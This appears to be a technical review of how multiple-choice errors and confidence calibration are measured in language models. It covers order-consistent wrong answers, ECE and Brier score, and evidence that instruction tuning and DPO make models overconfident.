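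The certain errors tended to fall on the same questions under both introductions. By the probability measure, 18% to 36% of the questions with a certain error under either introduction had one under both, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. Random noise is a hard way to explain this overlap, but there are other possible explanations. The story about Bob may lead a model to imitate a mediocre student, although the child's introduction is less likely to have that effect. A model could also pass the knowledge check on a question with several acceptable answers, then give a different acceptable answer that is counted as an error. Simhi and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering out synonyms and near matches. They also filtered out negations and some badly formatted replies, and the filters together removed 10% to 45% of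 the apparent errors.

Their experiment had no answer options, but it suggests how a model could make the same error in every ordering of a question it can answer. Rotating the options leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so if the prompt's wording triggers the error, it can do so in all four rotations. A consistently wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, unless the tester has also tried other wordings.

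### Errors that rewording doesn't repair

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues use rewording to classify a model's wrong answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions, and took both greedy answers and random samples at four settings. They call the original error a semantic illusion if any variant produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty.

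With ten paraphrases and instructions to give only the answer, 62% of the errors were repairable in this sense, 36% were confabulations, and the model expressed uncertainty on the remaining 2%. When the instructions also allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and errors where it expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So on most of the questions where no rewording helped, the model could at least sometimes say that it didn't know.

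Missing knowledge is a reasonable explanation for confabulations, the errors that rewording doesn't repair. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving each method only the original question. The methods based on uncertainty had an average success rate of 29.5% on the repairable errors they flagged and 3.9% on the confabulations they flagged. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, and the others corrected very few. The 20% rate is still low, which leaves room for doubt about this explanation. The methods may have supplied the wrong facts, or the models may have failed to use the right ones.

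Luck aside, the 36% is an upper limit on missing knowledge, because testing more variants can turn a confabulation into a repairable error but never the reverse. But a single lucky answer also makes an error count as repairable, so the figure could be too low. On a typical repairable question, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Luck is a minor problem with written answers, but it would make the test useless for multiple choice. A model guessing among four options would be right at least once in ten variants 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so nearly every error would look repairable.

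A confabulation also needn't be the same answer each time. When asked for Australia's capital, a model could answer Sydney, Melbourne and Perth in turn without ever giving Canberra. Missing knowledge alone is more likely to produce this variation than a consistent wrong answer. If a model had no information about Australian cities, its preference for certain letters would determine its choice, so the city it chose would change when the options were reordered. For it to choose Sydney every time, something must make it rank Sydney first, such as the city's fame or a partly learned fact about its size.

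### Having to choose

On a multiple-choice test, even a slight preference for one option is enough to decide the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, suggest that a model may pick the option it ranks highest without judging the others wrong. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in every ordering, then showed it each option alone and asked whether that option was correct, yes or no. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% and rejected 73.0%. A general tendency to say yes may explain some of the wrong options the models accepted.

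The experimenters also replaced the right option with "None of the above", making that the correct answer. GPT-4o chose it 60.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 22.6%. Other models do badly with this option too, as the 14.5% in PopMCQ shows. The models may be treating a wrong option as good enough, or they may just avoid the phrase.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is more relevant to consistently incorrect answers. In questions that a model had got wrong, they replaced the option it had chosen with a meaningless string. The models then picked the right answer in 40% to 58% of cases on MMLU and in 31% to 49% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. A random choice among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. On MMLU, then, a single attractive wrong option had often kept the model from choosing the right one. In many other cases the model chose a different wrong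 option, which is more consistent with missing knowledge. The experiment included questions whether or not the model would repeat its error with the options reordered, so the proportions could differ for questions it consistently gets wrong.

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the correct sum. GPT-4o never passed, although it got every sum right when one option was correct. A warning that the answer might be missing raised its pass rate only to 0.9%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.1% to 99%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose an option when both were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple".

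These models date from 2024 and were following an instruction, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would have answered freely. Removing the instruction to reply only with a letter improved the results of the four models tested this way, and letting them reason in writing improved their results much more. In some model families, a base model also passed more often than its instruction-tuned version.

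On an ordinary benchmark, the right answer is nearly always among the options, so being forced to choose cannot by itself explain why a model fails to choose it every time. It can explain why a model that would otherwise say "I don't know" gives a wrong answer instead. The model may or may not give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered. Góral and colleagues presented their two options in both orders but averaged the scores, so a model that always chose the number 4 would have received the same score as one that always chose the letter A.

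## How is calibration measured for an instruction-tuned model?

A model that has to pick an option can still give its choice a low confidence. To test whether that confidence is well calibrated, the tester chooses a prompt, obtains a confidence for each answer, marks the answers right or wrong, groups them by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The choices made at each step can change the result.

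Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks already supply the data needed to measure calibration, which are a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. They found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Figures for instruction-tuned models therefore come mostly from outside researchers, whose methods differ.

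### Choosing the prompt

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU in three set-ups: the base model with a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", the instruction-tuned model with a plain prompt ending the same way, and the instruction-tuned model with the question inside its chat template. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of post-training, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the template. A study that compares a base model on plain text with a tuned model in a chat mixes the two effects.

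In the chat set-up, the experimenters prefilled the assistant's turn with "Answer:" because a chat model may otherwise open with a phrase such as "Sure". Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the four answer letters a combined 0.02, including 0.015 for B. Renormalising over the four letters gives B a confidence of 0.75, but that figure applies only to the 2% of replies that open with a letter.

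In older chat models, the most likely first letter can differ from the written answer. *My Answer is C* found that the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, although the prompt asked for a single letter. The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by letter and 41.0% when scored by text. It also refused to answer any question in the subject "moral scenarios", but its letter probabilities still produced an answer to each one. *Look at the Text* reports accuracies of 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by text for Gemma-7b-Instruct. Both papers date from 2024, when the mismatch was already much smaller for some models, such as 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b.

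Even after starting the reply for the model, the tester still has to decide which tokens count as the letter. Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that most models were better calibrated when the tester used the version with the space. For Gemma 3 4B, the choice of token changed the calibration error about fourfold. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by adding up the probabilities of "A", "A.", "a" and similar tokens before comparing the options.

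### Choosing the confidence readout

The table shows five common readouts for the first ordering of the Australian question, where the model chose B (Sydney). The letter probability comes from the earlier example, and the other values are invented.

| Readout | What the tester does | Confidence in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | Reads the renormalised probability of B | 0.64 |
| P(True) | Proposes "Sydney", asks whether it is right, and reads the probability of "True" | 0.80 |
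| Stated percentage | Asks the model to write a percentage | 0.90 |
| Verbal scale | Asks for a phrase between "very low" and "very high"; the model picks "high" | 0.83 |
| Agreement over samples | Asks ten times and counts how often the answer is Sydney | 0.60 |

P(True) itself comes from a multiple-choice question. In the format that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the prompt ends with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", so a model that favours the letter A will tend to have a higher P(True) whatever answer the tester proposes. Swapping the two labels and averaging the results would reduce this effect. Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and much better calibrated with them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence in a chat was higher when the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn than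 when it appeared in the user's.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to state the probability that each option was correct, and divided the numbers by their sum if they didn't add up to 1. Models tend to round these probabilities. On one question set, 91.4% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models.

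A verbal scale needs a rule for turning phrases into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, which puts "high" at 0.83. If answers marked "high" are right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident on this scale, but it would be perfectly calibrated if "high" were set at 0.70.

Measuring confidence by agreement over samples takes the most computation, because the model must answer each question many times. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with P(True), stated confidence and a token-probability score, using long written answers to science and mathematics questions. Only agreement was well calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, they presented each option separately and had the model judge it right or wrong ten times, so the result may not carry over to agreement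 when the model chooses a letter. They warn that wrong answers the model repeats would get high confidence, but they saw no sign that this happened systematically in their data.

### Models that reason before they answer

Letter probabilities are especially hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare letter probabilities with stated confidence, but they realised that once the reasoning contains a sentence like "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow. Its probability then mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat its conclusion. Molfese and colleagues excluded the letter readout from their chain-of-thought tests because it cannot handle such replies.

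*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a workaround for two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 235B. On two of the datasets, the experimenters stopped the reasoning 95% of the way through, asked for the current answer and read the option probabilities. The models had committed to an answer by that point, so the workaround probably reduces the problem without removing it.

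A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different estimates, because only the second can draw on what the model worked out. Low confidence before a difficult calculation and high confidence after it can both be well calibrated.

### From marked answers to a calibration error

Some replies contain no usable answer or confidence, and leaving them out can change the sample. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logical reasoning questions from the law school test. Across the study, they also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". If models fail to give usable replies more often on hard questions, the remaining set is easier than the original.

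The most common summary of the remaining answers is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts N answers into M groups, called bins, by confidence. For each bin m, nₘ is the number of answers, accₘ the share that are right and confₘ their average confidence. Then:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 80 answers a confidence of 0.95 and 20 a confidence of 0.55.

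| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.17. A reliability diagram plots the same data as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points are (0.95, 0.75) and (0.55, 0.50), both below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in both bins.

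Average confidence is 0.87 and accuracy is 0.70, so overconfidence is 0.17, the same as the ECE. The two are equal only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If 15 of the 20 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident by 0.20 in that bin. The ECE would have risen to 0.20, while overconfidence would have fallen to 0.12.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence cᵢ and its mark yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

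Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example, a right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The Brier score is 0.2325, and lower is better. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes how this score splits into calibration and refinement. The calibration part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.0325. The refinement part, here 0.20, depends on how mixed right and wrong answers are at each level of confidence. Correcting the confidences to 0.75 and 0.50 would remove the calibration part and leave the refinement part unchanged.

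### Bins, variants and sampling error

Most studies use ten bins of equal width, from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. With four options, the top renormalised probability is at least 0.25, so the lowest two bins stay empty when the tester scores only chosen answers. Most of an instruction-tuned model's answers often fall in the highest bin, where a single average represents all of them. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for confidences of exactly 1.

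The alternative is to put the same number of answers in each bin. Kadavath and colleagues did this, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports only this version, under the name adaptive calibration error. This spreads answers with similar confidences over several bins, but when many answers share the same confidence, as happens with rounded percentages, the result can depend on the order of the tied answers. If the 100 answers above are divided into ten bins of ten, and the data file lists right answers before wrong ones at each confidence, every bin will be entirely right or entirely wrong, and the ECE will be 0.32 instead of 0.17.

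Moore and colleagues choose the number of bins based on the data. Their method, ECESweep, uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

The root-mean-square version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the example it gives √0.0325, or 0.18. With the same answers, bins and weights, it can never be smaller than the ECE. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an ECE of 0.317 and a root-mean-square error of 0.071 for one tuned model. The two figures must therefore have been calculated with different answers, bins or weights, and the difference between them can't be used to judge the model.

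A class-wise version computes a separate error for each letter and averages the results. It can reveal miscalibration on one letter that pooling all the letters would hide. Kadavath and colleagues measured calibration for option D alone after replacing it with "none of the above" on MMLU. Calibration for D became much worse because their models chose it too rarely.

Sampling error affects every version. In the worked example, the accuracy of the 20 less confident answers has a standard error of about 0.11, so their gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.20 among the other 80 is about four standard errors. Sampling error also raises the ECE on average, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 0.7, the expected ECE with ten equal-count bins is about 0.11 on 100 questions and about 0.04 on 1,000.

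Many researchers estimate the uncertainty in the ECE by bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the test questions with replacement and recomputing the ECE each time. Müller and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both use 1,000 resamples. The bootstrap shows how much the ECE varies but doesn't remove its upward bias.

The number of questions also matters, and it is not always obvious. Of the 18 MMLU accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report for their first experiment, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285. This suggests that most of the runs used 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than the full test set of about 14,000. An accuracy of 70% on 285 questions has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Sampling error of this size might explain differences in calibration of one or two points, but not large ones.

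### One answer or all four options

Michael and colleagues computed ECE from only the option the model chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used every option, counting each question as four predictions, one of them correct. Kadavath and colleagues drew their reliability diagrams from all options but computed ECE from only the top one, which they say makes the ECE larger.

Suppose a model always gives its top option 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05, and the top option is right 70% of the time. The top-answer ECE is 0.15. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time on average, so the model is underconfident in them by 0.05. Over all four, the ECE is:

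(1/4) × 0.15 + (3/4) × 0.05 = 0.075

The calibration error has halved, although the model's answers and probabilities are the same. Because the probabilities add up to 1, any excess probability on the top option is matched by an equal total shortfall across the others, and averaging over more options makes the error smaller. With ten options, the same excess of 0.15 would give an all-option ECE of only 0.03. Comparing results from papers that score different sets of options is therefore meaningless unless someone recomputes one of the figures.

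The relation changes again when the tester asks about each option separately, as with P(True) or a stated percentage, because these confidences don't have to add up to 1. A model that gives "100%" for all four options has an average confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.25, so its ECE is 0.75. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found calibration errors nearly that high, up to about 0.71, with stated percentages. Errors that large suggest that a model gives high confidence to nearly every option, which is a different fault from being overconfident only in the one it chose.

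### What a low ECE can hide

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check because it is the same for all of them. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this case. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a method that always outputs the same confidence gets an ECE of 0.01.

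AUROC detects the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. If all confidences are equal, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The worked example with 80 and 20 answers has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 600 pairs and ties in 1,300, so AUROC is (600 + 650) / 2,100, or about 0.60.

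| Measure | 80 answers at 0.95, 20 at 0.55 | All 100 answers at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2325 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers at 0.90 or above | 20 | 0 |

The constant model scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, although only the other model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this ability but not calibration, since it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) and *CALIBER* both recommend reading all three measures together.

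Müller and colleagues describe a related failure in instruction-tuned models. When the probability of the chosen letter is nearly always close to 1, the ECE roughly equals the error rate. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 1 and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05, even though its wrong answers also have a confidence of 1. As models become more accurate, their ECE can fall simply because they make fewer mistakes.

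### Consistent errors inside a calibrated average

A model can also be too confident about one kind of question and not confident enough about another, while its average accuracy at each confidence level still matches its confidence. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this error grouping loss and reports that it remained substantial in image and text classifiers even after they had been calibrated on average. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a language-model example in which a standard adjustment improved the Brier score but increased the grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14.

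An average can hide consistently incorrect answers even more completely. Two models could each answer 100 four-option questions under the four rotations, give every answer a confidence of 0.80, and get 80 right in each ordering. The first gets the same 20 questions wrong every time, with the same wrong answer to each. The second gets a different 20 questions wrong in each ordering, which is the most flipping the flip cap allows at this accuracy.

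| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE in every ordering | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score in every ordering | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUROC in every ordering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 80% |
| Consistently incorrect share | 20% | 0% |

Pooling the 400 answers doesn't help, because each model still has 320 right answers at a confidence of 0.80. The ECE, the Brier score and AUROC use only the confidence of each answer and whether it is right, so they don't measure whether two wrong answers to the same question are the same option.

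Computing an ECE for the consistently incorrect questions alone would be misleading, because their accuracy is zero by definition and any confidence would count as overconfidence. It is fairer to group questions by whether the answer stayed the same across orderings and compare confidence with accuracy in each group. Even this wouldn't flag the first model, because all its answers are stable and 80% of them are right.

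A calibration result for a multiple-choice test should therefore be reported with AUROC, the consistently incorrect share and the high-confidence error rate. The high-confidence error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and have confidence at or above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, this rate is 20% in the worked example.

A rate of confident errors should be reported with its denominator, because those 20 errors are also 25% of the model's confident answers and 67% of its mistakes. The report should also include how confidence was measured, since a threshold of 0.90 on letter probabilities selects different answers than a threshold of 90% on the model's stated confidence. The rate can also fall without any answer changing, for example if temperature scaling lowers every confidence below the threshold, but the consistently incorrect share would not change.

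## Does instruction tuning make models overconfident?

Instruction-tuned models are usually more overconfident than their base models when researchers measure confidence by the probability of the answer letter. The effect is less consistent with other measures and tasks, and some models are better calibrated after tuning.

### The early finding

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also ran a quick experiment on models further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

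If post-training multiplied every logit by 2.5, Sydney's share of the four letters' probability in the first ordering of the Australian question would rise from 0.644 to 0.918, and dividing by 2.5 would reverse this. Such scaling makes a model more confident in its errors but doesn't change its most probable answer to any ordering, so its consistently incorrect share stays the same. Under random sampling, however, errors would repeat more often, as they do at a lower temperature.

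He and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found the same contrast between base and tuned models. In their own tests on seven tasks, every tuned version of Llama and Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, had a higher average calibration error than its base model. The accuracy gap between base and tuned models shrank or reversed as the models grew, but the calibration gap remained. Including worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration but barely changed the tuned models' calibration.

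The degree of overconfidence can vary greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The two models are from different generations, so the difference can't be attributed to post-training.

### Tuning or the chat template?

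Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the three set-ups described earlier to separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat template on MMLU. The table shows the ECE computed from letter probabilities.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
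| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, tuning added 0.13 to the error and the template another 0.03. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write these changes as 13.1% and 2.74%, meaning percentage points; tuning roughly tripled the error. The models' accuracy rose by 3.7 points at the same time, so they didn't become overconfident by getting worse at the test. The effect of tuning ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. The template's effect on any one model could be sampling noise, but the template raised the error for all six.

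Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these as errors over all four options, but the figures for Gemma 3 4B don't fit that description. With the chat template, it was right 58.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. Averaged over all four options, a wrong answer can score at most 0.5 and a right one at most 0.25, so the model's score could not exceed about 0.35. If only the chosen option counted, a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would score 0.419. The published figures therefore look like errors on the chosen option, which can be about twice as large as errors over all four. This affects comparisons with other papers more than comparisons between the columns of the table.

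The experimenters then asked the models for their confidence in each option separately, using the three readouts below. The value for each readout is the mean ECE over the same six models.

| Readout | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

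Tuning raised the error for every model with every readout. The template raised it in 12 of the 18 cases and lowered it in the other six, so its effect is much less certain than tuning's.

### Confident errors on short factual questions

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many wrong answers reach very high confidence, which a higher average error doesn't show. They compared five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 factual questions with short written answers and no options. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as confident at 0.95 or above.

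| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Wrong among confident answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

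The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models, partly because they gave confident answers more often. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave 3.6 times as many confident answers as its base model, and the share that were wrong grew tenfold. The last column is the better guide to calibration. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, the base models were wrong about as often as that confidence implies, and the tuned models were wrong far more often.

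The tuned models were also less accurate, by 8 to 11 points, but that explains little of the rise. Qwen3-8B made only 14% more errors in total after tuning. The drop in accuracy is odd, since tuning raised accuracy on MMLU. It may come from the difference in prompts, since the base models received worked examples and the tuned models received their chat templates.

The confidence measure, a geometric mean of token probabilities, may exaggerate the change. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. If that token is the whole answer, the measured confidence is 0.6. If it appears in a six-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the measured confidence rises to 0.91, although the probability of "Sydney" is the same. If tuned models tended to write longer replies than base models, that alone would have made them appear more confident.

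To test the effect of the template, Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompt as their base versions. Their introduction reports that confident errors were still 4.1 to 6.0 times as common as in the base models, but the range in their table is 4.1 to 13.7. Counts for the same model also differ between tables, so that tuning multiplied Qwen3-8B's confident errors by 35 in one and by 10 in another. Tuning increased confident errors throughout, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

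Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the increase. Yet by their counts, the plain prompt removed between 47% and 83% of the tuned models' confident errors. The prompt mattered much more in their tests than in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on MMLU, perhaps because the latter had already started the reply with "Answer:", so the model only had to give the letter.

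The experimenters also drew ten random samples for each confident error, and for 68.4% of the tuned models' errors, all ten gave the same wrong answer. This is less surprising given the sampling settings, which were a temperature of 0.7 and a restriction to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 or more is then the only candidate, and answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 consist mostly of such tokens. The repeated answers are self-consistent errors, but they are little guide to how many consistently incorrect answers the same models would give on a multiple-choice test, because there were no options to reorder.

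### Results that don't fit the pattern

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found that tuning did not consistently worsen calibration. Their models had to assign requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to one of 60 listed labels by writing the label. ECE was higher after tuning in five of the eight pairs of base and tuned models. It fell in the other three, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B. This split could be due to chance, since at least five of eight pairs would get worse 36% of the time if tuning made no difference.

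This evidence comes from 500 requests in a single dataset. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole written label as confidence and gave the models no worked examples. A study by He and colleagues found that base models are often underconfident in such conditions because they may begin their reply with something other than a label. Tuning could have lowered the ECE by training the models to write a label straight away, even if it also made them overconfident about which label to write. ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so a lower ECE could reflect either this change or a real improvement in judgment.

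In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue that earlier work overestimated how much tuning harms calibration because it scored tokens instead of the meaning of whole answers. They drew ten answers per question from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and had GPT-4o mini rate how well the answers agreed with one another and with the correct answer. A model is well calibrated on this measure if its answers agree with the correct answer as much as with one another. Tian and colleagues had earlier found that tuning raised token-level ECE by 0.1 to 0.2 on three datasets. Wang and Holmes found much smaller increases, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

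Wang and Holmes tested a newer model than Tian and colleagues did, so the measure may not be the only reason for the difference. They also got a different result from Huang and colleagues on whether disagreement among samples reveals errors. In Wang and Holmes's tests, leaving out answers with low agreement worked about as well after tuning as before, or better. Huang and colleagues found that a similar measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than guessing.

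On ordinary benchmarks, a model that knows the answer should be nearly certain, so high confidence is not always a fault. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses a task where near-certainty is often unjustified. The researchers described people from US Census data by ten characteristics, including age, and asked models whether each person's income was above or below $50,000. People with the same characteristics can have different incomes, and even a conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million cases was right only 82% of the time.

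The experimenters offered the answers as options A and B, in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. Base models gave scores close to 0.5 and tended to be underconfident. Tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Tuning moved the average confidence of Llama 3 70B from 0.07 below its accuracy to 0.22 above it. It increased the ECE in six of the eight pairs, including some where the base model was already badly underconfident. The ECE fell in the other two, from 0.25 to 0.19 for Yi 34B and from 0.17 to 0.16 for Mixtral 8x7B.

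In a second test, Cruz and colleagues asked the models for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000. Seven of the eight tuned models were better calibrated this way than when they answered with letters. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning generally improves calibration when the model states a number, but on the income task it improved calibration in only four of the eight pairs of base and tuned models and worsened it in the other four.

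Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite ranking on MMLU, where stated percentages had the largest errors. This may be because the model has to estimate a fact about the world when the question is how many people of a certain description earn over $50,000, but has to assess a particular answer when the question is "How confident are you that B is correct?" Good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on the other.

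### Which stage of training raises confidence?

The first of the two post-training stages described earlier is called supervised fine-tuning and uses ordinary next-token training. For the second, the preference stage, some developers use RLHF and others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

He and colleagues tested two models on MMLU through these stages. Mistral 7B's confidence stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning, then rose a lot under DPO. Llama 7B's confidence rose throughout. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also reports that a Mistral 7B model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO, while the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. Both tests used the Zephyr models, a public series built on Mistral 7B, so they count as only one example of the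 pattern.

The 2025 paper explains the difference by the type of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A loss is proper if a model does best on average by giving the true probabilities. The ordinary next-token loss is proper. If a sentence in the training text ends with "Sydney" 60% of the time, the model minimises its loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. DPO's loss does not reward accurate answer probabilities like this. But the Llama result shows that a proper loss is not enough to preserve calibration. It rewards accurate probabilities on the fine-tuning data, and these may not carry over to exam questions.

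### Growing margins

DPO's formula suggests how confidence could keep rising. For one pair of responses, let m be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, multiplied by a constant. The loss for the pair is:

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss is 0.69 when m is 0, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. With one judgment per pair, a larger m always lowers the loss for that pair, so minimising the loss pushes the two responses further apart however slight the preference was. If people had judged the same pair many times and split 60 to 40, the average loss would be lowest at an m of about 0.41.

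Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting how far the margin could grow while training Mistral-7B. The model made up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. This is good evidence that growing margins contribute to these errors, but about two-thirds remained, so either the limit was too loose or there are other causes.

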